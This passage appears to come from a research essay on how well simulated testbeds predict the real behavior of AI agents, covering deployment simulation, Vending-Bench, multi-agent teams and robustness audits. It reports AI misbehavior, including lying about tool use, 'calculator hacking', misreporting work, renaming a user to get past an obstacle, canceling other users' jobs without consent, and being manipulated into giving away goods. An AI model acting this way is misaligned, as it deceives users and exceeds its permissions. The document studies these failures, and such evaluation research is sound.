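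A much simpler method did better by forecasting that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this "no change" forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better on average. Williams and colleagues note that the simulation was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favors the simulation, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

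Four of the 20 show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | "No change" forecast | Simulation's forecast | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. But the simulation clearly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed.

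To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of its own real conversations. The model and the users were then the same as in deployment, so any large difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. These surroundings caused the biggest errors. If they had matched deployment exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's own, which they have since fixed. Differences involving tools are harder to fix, because the result of a web search or the contents of a file may have changed since the original conversation.

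The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they had registered before the release did not significantly beat either the usual tests or the assumption of no change. The same grader also produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehavior it can't detect is missing from both, and the two will agree despite the omission.

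### How much of the world was real?

The simulated conversations were very hard to tell from real ones. When asked to sort records into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It labeled almost every record from traditional evaluations as a test, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations aren't surprising, since everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply was real.

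A second experiment, which relied more on invented material, used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session, and GPT-5.4 made up the results of any tools GPT-5.5 used. Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged which session in each pair was real. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the GPT-5.4 simulator the record of the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly chance. A judge model from another company might have detected habits that GPT-5.4 misses in its own writing. Still, the improvement came largely from real records, and the simulator model stayed the same.

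Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what the model had done. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user.

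Sheahan and Carroll also report evidence that invented audits can rank models much as real conversation openings do. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat openings, and GPT-5.4 flagged replies it judged misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, in which a model improvises the whole audit. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, instead of the rare and serious misconduct it targets. The scores also follow a similar trend over time, so part of the agreement may only reflect differences between newer and older models. And the WildChat ranking is based on replies to old chats, not on what the models did in deployment.

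These forecasts all started from conversations in which people wrote the users' messages. The study is therefore good evidence for using real material, but it doesn't validate worlds that a generator made up. The kitchen firm could do the equivalent by taking messages that staff sent to last year's agent and having the new agent write the next reply. The sales manager's message would then be as terse or muddled as it was in real use. But the method stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the agent gives in when the manager writes back. It also can't forecast very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

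### A simulated shop and a real one

A few tasks, the best known being running a vending machine, exist in both simulated and real versions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers from the web. Daily sales come from a formula, with no model playing the customers. GPT-4o chooses each product's normal price, normal sales and sensitivity to price, and the formula uses these to calculate sales, adjusting for the weekday and the weather. For example, with a sensitivity of 1.5, a drink priced 20 percent above normal sells 30 percent less.

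Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then joined Anthropic in setting up a real shop, partly to see how the simulated research would carry over. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month or so:

| | Vending-Bench | The real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Nine models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Suppliers | Emails by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, posing as a wholesaler |
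| Customers | A formula | Anthropic's employees, who could message the agent |
| Attempts | Five per model | One |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and the one person who tried it with $844 | The shop lost money |

Nobody had made a forecast, and the model, suppliers and customers all differed, so the loss isn't a failed prediction. The reasons for it are more informative. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid. None of this could happen in Vending-Bench, where customers only choose whether to buy. More realistic sales figures in the simulation wouldn't have exposed these weaknesses.

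In both the benchmark and the real shop, however, an agent lost track of its situation during a long task. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. In the real shop, the agent described a conversation with an employee who didn't exist, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Testing whether the benchmark also predicts how often this happens would take many more shops.

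By August 2025, seven real machines were serving more than 500 users in total. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, and one had sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. But the customers worked at AI companies and similar firms, and on most days several of them tried to trick the agent, which Andon Labs admits may have made the test less realistic. A real deployment can therefore be unrepresentative too, and an agent that fails there might do better with customers who only want to buy a snack.

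Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, although staff could still exploit the agent. By then the agent had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and employees were tiring of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. The builders have since used what they learned to revise the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists delayed deliveries and suppliers who act against the agent's interests among the additions.

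In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk about the benchmark and the real businesses that followed it, Petersson (2026) calls imitating real customers "pretty much impossible". Real businesses have real customers, but a test in one can't be repeated under the same conditions. For example, results seemed to improve when Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT as the manager of a café in Stockholm, but Gemini had run the café during the burst of publicity around its opening.

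Petersson proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulating only what happens next. Andon Labs did this with a radio station where Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Petersson says that agents are much less likely to notice that such a copy is a simulation, especially in the first few turns. After that, they are again responding to invented material, and he doesn't compare what happened in any copy with what later happened in the real business.

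### Shoppers and interviewers

Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, tested a forecast about people. They found 20 online shops on Shopify that had changed their visual design, and measured how the change affected the rate at which visitors put something in their cart. Then 600 simulated shoppers per shop browsed the old and new designs in a real web browser. The researchers built each shop's personas from records of what its own visitors had clicked on, and also tried removing parts of the system:

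| Simulated shoppers | Shops where the direction was right | Correlation with the real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Personas from the shop's own visitors | 69% | 0.64 |
| Personas from visitors to similar shops | 62% | 0.27 |
| A shopping goal but no persona | 52% | 0.27 |
| Own-visitor personas, but no memory of earlier steps | 55% | 0.29 |

Castelo and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that such shoppers can "reliably predict" the results of design tests. Getting 69 percent of 20 shops right means about 14, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time. The real figures come from comparing customers before and after each change, without random assignment, though the researchers excluded shops where promotions or seasonal effects might have interfered. They also chose shops where the design had made a measurable difference, so the study doesn't show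 whether the simulation can identify a change that has no effect.

The fall in correlation from 0.64 to 0.27 is the more useful finding for people building testbeds. The personas that produced the lower correlation were still based on real shoppers, but from other, similar shops. The staff of an invented company are even further removed from real people.

*InterviewPlayground* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of an agent in conversation. It covers AI interviewers that question people for research, and it paired simulated studies with human ones that used the same interviewer and topic. The interviewers' scores for response quality and interviewer behavior correlated between the two versions, and their rankings were similar. The paper cautions against judging people's subjective experience of an interview without asking them. The agreement between the simulated and human studies is encouraging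 for conversations in which one side asks questions and the other answers. But someone answering a researcher's questions has little reason to push the interviewer into breaking a rule, so the result may not extend to the sales manager.

### When the same pass means different things

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that controls a smart home and has to switch lights on or off. It compared matched trials in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights. The task has no social side, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

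The simulator passed all 240 light trials, and in the real home every light did eventually reach the right state, so the simulator was right by that standard. But when the agent checked, a fraction of a second after the command, the camera showed a light that had not yet responded in 42 trials, and the home's software reported the wrong state in 20 trials. Depending on the definition of success, the number of real failures ranged from none to all 240. Testing a forecast that an agent "will succeed" therefore requires defining success and when to check for it. The kitchen firm has the same problem if its simulated bank settles every payment at once while the real one takes two days, because an agent that checks too early might pay the same claim twice.

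Zhan and colleagues also added a second simulator, which agreed with the first on every trial that both could judge. In 21 of those 120 trials, the real light had not visibly responded, but both simulators had passed all 21. This is a physical example of how swapping generators can't reveal an assumption they share.

Real measurements did help with prediction. The researchers used trials in the home to estimate how likely each type of action was to fail despite a pass. They then used those estimates, unchanged, to predict failures in a setup they had not physically measured, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The estimates beat a cruder baseline in all 11 sessions, but a simple table of each device's past delays beat the estimates in seven of the eight later sessions. All 11 sessions took place in one home, so the numbers themselves probably don't apply to other homes.

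### Has anyone checked an invented organization?

No published study appears to have compared how agents behave in a wholly invented organization with how the same agents behave in a real one. Hua and Lian came closest, because their pharmaceutical company was reconstructed from a real firm's records. But their agents worked only in the reconstruction, so the study shows how the choice of materials affects scores, not how the agents would have performed in the firm.

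*Workerville* (2026) varies the supervisor, the peers and the agent's memory in an invented workplace and measures the effect on harmful conduct, but it says that whether these effects persist in production "requires further validation". *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* explains that such checks are difficult because outsiders often can't see a firm's internal decisions, the records have gaps, and nobody can rerun a real firm with one thing changed. It therefore judges realism mainly by whether the simulated organization behaves in a meaningful way, which is much easier to establish than a correct forecast.

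These obstacles are serious for anyone who wants to validate a simulation of a whole organization, but a narrow forecast avoids most of them. For example, if a firm already lets an agent handle expense claims, its bookkeeper can use the ledger to count how many paid claims lack a receipt and compare that count with the simulation's forecast.

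## Which claims can a testbed support, and how can it be made to support more?

A forecast of how often an agent will pay claims without receipts needs a very realistic testbed. Researchers also make more modest claims, and a firm that is far too artificial for a forecast may be good enough for those. Four kinds of claim need different amounts of realism:

| Claim | In the kitchen firm | What has to be realistic |
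|---|---|---|
| An agent can do something | An agent paid a manager's claim without a receipt | The choice itself: working tools, a real alternative and no instruction to pay |
| One condition makes it likelier | Agents pay more often for managers than for fitters | Whatever could hide or reverse the effect of rank |
| A given mechanism causes it | They pay because they defer to rank | Whatever the mechanism needs in order to work, and whatever would trigger a rival mechanism |
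| It will happen at a given rate | An agent will pay 12 percent of such claims | Nearly everything that affects the decision, including how often each situation arises |

A comparison needs less realism than a rate, but a comparison made in an unrealistic firm can still mislead. If the ledger is so tidy that the agent refuses every claim without a receipt, it refuses managers and fitters alike, and rank seems not to matter even if it would in a real firm.

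Rates are harder to establish because they depend on how often each situation comes up, as well as on what the agent does in it. Suppose an agent pays 30 percent of claims without receipts when the firm's owner is away, and 2 percent when the owner is in the office. If half of these claims arrive while the owner is away, the agent pays 16 percent overall. If only a tenth do, it pays about 5 percent. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, and without information about the owner's travel, the generator's choice between them is a guess.

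### Why conduct in an invented firm is real conduct

A testbed can show what an agent is capable of even if the simulated staff don't resemble any human society. A simulated sales manager stands in for a person, but the agent being tested represents only itself. When an agent in TheAgentCompany renamed a user to get past an obstacle, it really did choose to do that.

In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to turn published experiments on people into programs in which language models can take part. They similarly hold that a claim about people needs evidence that the models match people, but that in a study of AI behavior a departure from the human result is informative too.

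The argument is even stronger when the agent's colleagues would also be AI agents in deployment. The other team members in the test are then the ones the company would use, so the test's validity doesn't depend on whether they resemble people.

But the argument covers only what the agent did in response to what it saw. It doesn't establish that a real office would put the agent in that position. If the agent took the firm for fiction, it still paid the claim, but it may have believed it was playing a game. The argument also doesn't justify every description of the act. A researcher who says the agent "gave in to pressure" has to assume that the manager's message would count as pressure among people, which is another claim about human offices.

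### When a team is less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 500 patient records are synthetic but based on a real clinical dataset. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal.

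The instructions call for a program that catches at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95 percent of them means treating at least 27. Even if the program treats nobody else, the average cost is (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445. The agents therefore have to choose between safety and cost, and code measures their choice by counting the cases caught.

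Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable Claude models. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles and had to weigh misinformation against page views. The articles came from an existing collection of true and false news, but the view counts were invented. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

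These results are good evidence that a team can be less careful than a single agent, and that working in a team made this more likely in both tasks. The researchers changed the arrangement themselves, typically ran each one about 30 times per model, and needed no simulated people. But the gaps aren't estimates of a general rate, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap, and both tasks force a conflict that many projects don't have. The news task's safety target could not be met even on its own. It allowed 5 percent misinformation in a list of 50 articles, but the test set had only 45 true articles, so at least 10 percent of any list had to be false.

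Srinivasan and colleagues also propose a mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams in the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points.

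This evidence is weaker than it looks. Thirteen of the 20 points come from the last behavior, trying to fix the program, which would be expected to accompany a better program. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

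The team's experiments are more convincing. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually narrowed the gap in the sepsis task, but telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. If the teams had only needed a reminder about safety, both instructions should have worked. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

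The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects. The results are weaker evidence, because a Claude model scored the proposals of other Claude models, using principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The gap was clear only for the oldest model, Opus 4.1.

### When each agent serves a different person

In *Aligning AI Teams*, all the agents work toward a shared goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, instead gave each agent its own user, with all the users competing for something scarce. They compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone. Language models helped write all 77 scenarios, but programs score the outcomes from the logs. In three of the four settings, the results for two Claude models were:

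| Setting and score | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared queue for software changes: value of changes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

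In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together. A single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did, even though the separate agents could message each other.

The comparison holds for models from more than one company, so it is good evidence about these settings. But it doesn't identify a cause, because the single agent differs from the group in several ways at once. The single agent sees every request, makes every decision and never has to wait for a message.

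Paliskara and colleagues therefore tried changing one thing at a time. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but it received the request before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Of these reruns, 73 percent honored the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without any change. So ordering too early probably caused many of the failures. How often this happens outside the testbed will depend on how real ordering services deliver messages to agents.

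In the clinic, some of the failures depend on what the builders count as good practice. An agent fails if it sends an urgent patient to the emergency department, or books a later day, instead of displacing a routine appointment. When the researchers gave the separate agents three instructions, including one to insist on a same-day booking, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. That is well above the single agent's rate, but the single agent didn't have these instructions. Much of what looked like poor coordination may therefore have been uncertainty about the clinic's rules. Clinic staff could say whether the builders' rule is right.

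The study also reports that GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The logs show that the agents can interfere with each other's jobs. It is less certain that they lacked consent, because a Claude model judged that and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

Neither study shows that a remedy will work in a new setting. Adding a lead to the groups that shared a computing budget improved their results at every group size. But letting only a lead check out the group orders worked about as well as running them again. A company that wants to put a lead in charge of its agents should test that arrangement on its own kind of work.

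### What each remedy repairs

Builders have several ways to make an invented organization support stronger claims. The first is to stop its documents from contradicting each other. In *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), a program keeps track of the facts, such as who is on call and which system has failed, and a language model writes the messages about them. The model can also propose events, but the program checks each one before it happens.

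In a test on ten incidents, OrgForge's documents scored 0.996 out of 1 for agreement with the recorded facts. Documents that a model wrote from a short brief scored about 0.54. Letting the model see its earlier documents made them much more consistent with each other but hardly more accurate, because the model repeated its own inventions. Flynt calls this "consistent hallucination". A builder who checks only for contradictions will miss it. The exact size of OrgForge's lead is uncertain because the test scored the two kinds of document against different sets of facts.

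OrgForge doesn't ensure that the facts resemble those of a real office. Two people in the same department start with a tie of strength 10.5, two department heads with 5.5, and any other pair with 0.5. When the stress of a well-connected employee rises above 65, a quarter of the excess spreads to that person's contacts each day. Flynt chose these numbers by hand, and a simulated company could follow them exactly without behaving like any real one. In the kitchen firm, this method would make every document agree that the dinner cost 480 dollars, but the builder still wouldn't know how many of last year's claims should lack a receipt.

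A second remedy is to borrow material from a real organization. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a test of email agents, uses 65 new messages based on business themes and working relationships from Enron's archive. Its task topics came partly from requests people had made to an earlier prototype, so a model is less likely to have invented them. But 65 messages is a very small mailbox, and realistic themes don't reproduce the volume or rhythm of real mail.

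Basing tasks on real themes doesn't fix the scoring either. The best of the eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5 percent of the 206 tasks, although 99.7 percent of its tool calls went through. It passed 48 percent of the 54 tasks that seemed to need tools or a mailbox it didn't have, but only 28 percent of the others. Singh and colleagues note that those 54 tasks were more often scored by a model's judgment alone. They don't establish why the pass rate was higher, but a test in which an agent does better on tasks it seems unequipped for may not be measuring completed work. The judge also runs on the same model service as one of the tested agents, and the researchers didn't measure whether it favored that agent.

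Replacing the language models with simple rules is a good way to find out whether a result depends on how models act. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the market for AI systems, with language models playing the developers, funders and regulator, while consumers and test scores followed fixed rules. They tested whether keeping a benchmark's questions secret brings its scores closer to user satisfaction. With language models in those roles, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on 3. When simple rules replaced the models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 9. The direction of the effect was the same in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

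Comparing the simulation with a version that uses rules is a stronger check than switching to another language model, because the rules don't share the models' training. But both versions use the same scoring formula, so the comparison doesn't test it, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge. In the version with rules, more than 90 percent of the effect came directly from that formula. The researchers also rate how well data support each assumption. Every score depends on their figures for which skills each benchmark rewards, and they simply chose those figures. They therefore offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a predictor.

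The kitchen firm could use the same check. The builder would replace the model playing the sales manager with a script that always sends the same three messages. If the agent still pays more of the manager's claims than a fitter's, the result doesn't depend on how a model plays the manager.

Three other remedies have come up already, and each also leaves a fault in place:

- **Several generators:** A crossed design exposes home advantage, but not an assumption that all the generators share.
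- **Altered wording:** Rewording and reordering the prompt exposes results that depend on an accident of presentation, but only if somebody thinks of the right alteration. Bin Tareaf's original set of alterations didn't include the shuffled name lists that overturned his first explanation of how conventions formed. He added them after reading transcripts.
- **Human anchors:** These expose simulated groups that behave unlike people. But three of SILICA's seven anchors rest on a single experiment, and Bin Tareaf found that he had copied two figures in one of them incorrectly. An anchor also says little about a tested agent that nobody expects to behave like a person.

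Real records can fix more than any of these, as the event triggers did for simulated email, but they make the testbed resemble only the organization that supplied them.

### How strong is the claim?

Bin Tareaf grades each finding from SILICA by the tests it has passed:

| Grade | What the finding has to do |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Appear under the standard rules in at least one model |
| Robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80 percent of the altered versions, in at least three families of models, and not reverse when the payoffs stop favoring the familiar result |
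| Transferable | Also match the human figure within a margin set in advance, with transcripts that fit the mechanism known from people |

Only the finding that groups form conventions is graded robust, and no finding is graded transferable. The plan that Bin Tareaf published before the first run didn't include these grades. The finding on conventions also met the three-family minimum exactly, so a slightly stricter rule would have left every result exploratory.

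*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* proposes that stronger claims should pass stricter checks. A suggestion for further study needs a modest audit, an explanation needs a broader one, and policy advice needs the most thorough. In each audit, researchers state the claim, list the design choices that might affect it, and decide in advance what results would uphold it. They then vary those choices and label the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

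A claim's label depends on whether the change that altered the result ought to matter. In the paper's example, 100 simulated users with fixed opinions on AI regulation interact on a social network. In one starting network, 46 percent of interactions were between users on the same side. The share was 54 percent in another, where modestly more of the initial ties were between like-minded users. Real networks also differ in this way, so a claim that such users mostly talk to their own side should be limited to networks of the second kind. If reformatting the users' profiles had caused the change instead, the claim would be implementation-sensitive.

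Auditing every design choice would take far too many resources, so the paper recommends starting with those closest to the claimed mechanism and testing several families of models. A result that passes the audit can still be wrong if every version of the simulation shares an unrealistic assumption.

Now take the claim that agents pay more unsupported expense claims for managers than for fitters. Suppose a developer gets these invented results, with enough runs that chance is not a concern:

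| Version of the firm | Managers' claims paid | Fitters' claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% |
| "Refuse" listed before "approve" | 28% | 11% |
| Personas written as tables | 33% | 12% |
| A second generator writes the firm | 24% | 9% |
| Managers and fitters send identical scripted messages | 27% | 10% |
| A third of past claims lack receipts | 55% | 54% |

Given the first row, the claim is exploratory. Managers have a clear advantage in five of the six versions, or 83 percent, which just meets SILICA's requirement for altered versions. To call the claim robust, the developer would still need to get similar results from agents in three families and check that the pattern doesn't reverse when the tax office fines the firm for each missing receipt.

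The condition in the last row ought to change the agent's behavior, because past practice is a good reason to treat a rule differently. Once the office has stopped enforcing the rule, rank makes almost no difference. The claim therefore needs the qualifier "in firms that enforce their receipt rule".

The scripted messages rule out the explanation that managers write more persuasively. They don't establish that the agent defers to rank, since it may believe that managers are allowed to waive the rule. The developer could add a sentence saying that only the owner can waive it. If the difference then disappears, the agent was probably mistaken about the managers' authority, but if it remains, deference becomes more likely.

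None of this makes 30 percent a forecast. SILICA's highest grade would also require a match with human bookkeepers, which suits a claim about people but not one about an agent. For an agent, the equivalent is a similar difference between managers and fitters in its own record at real firms that enforce the rule.
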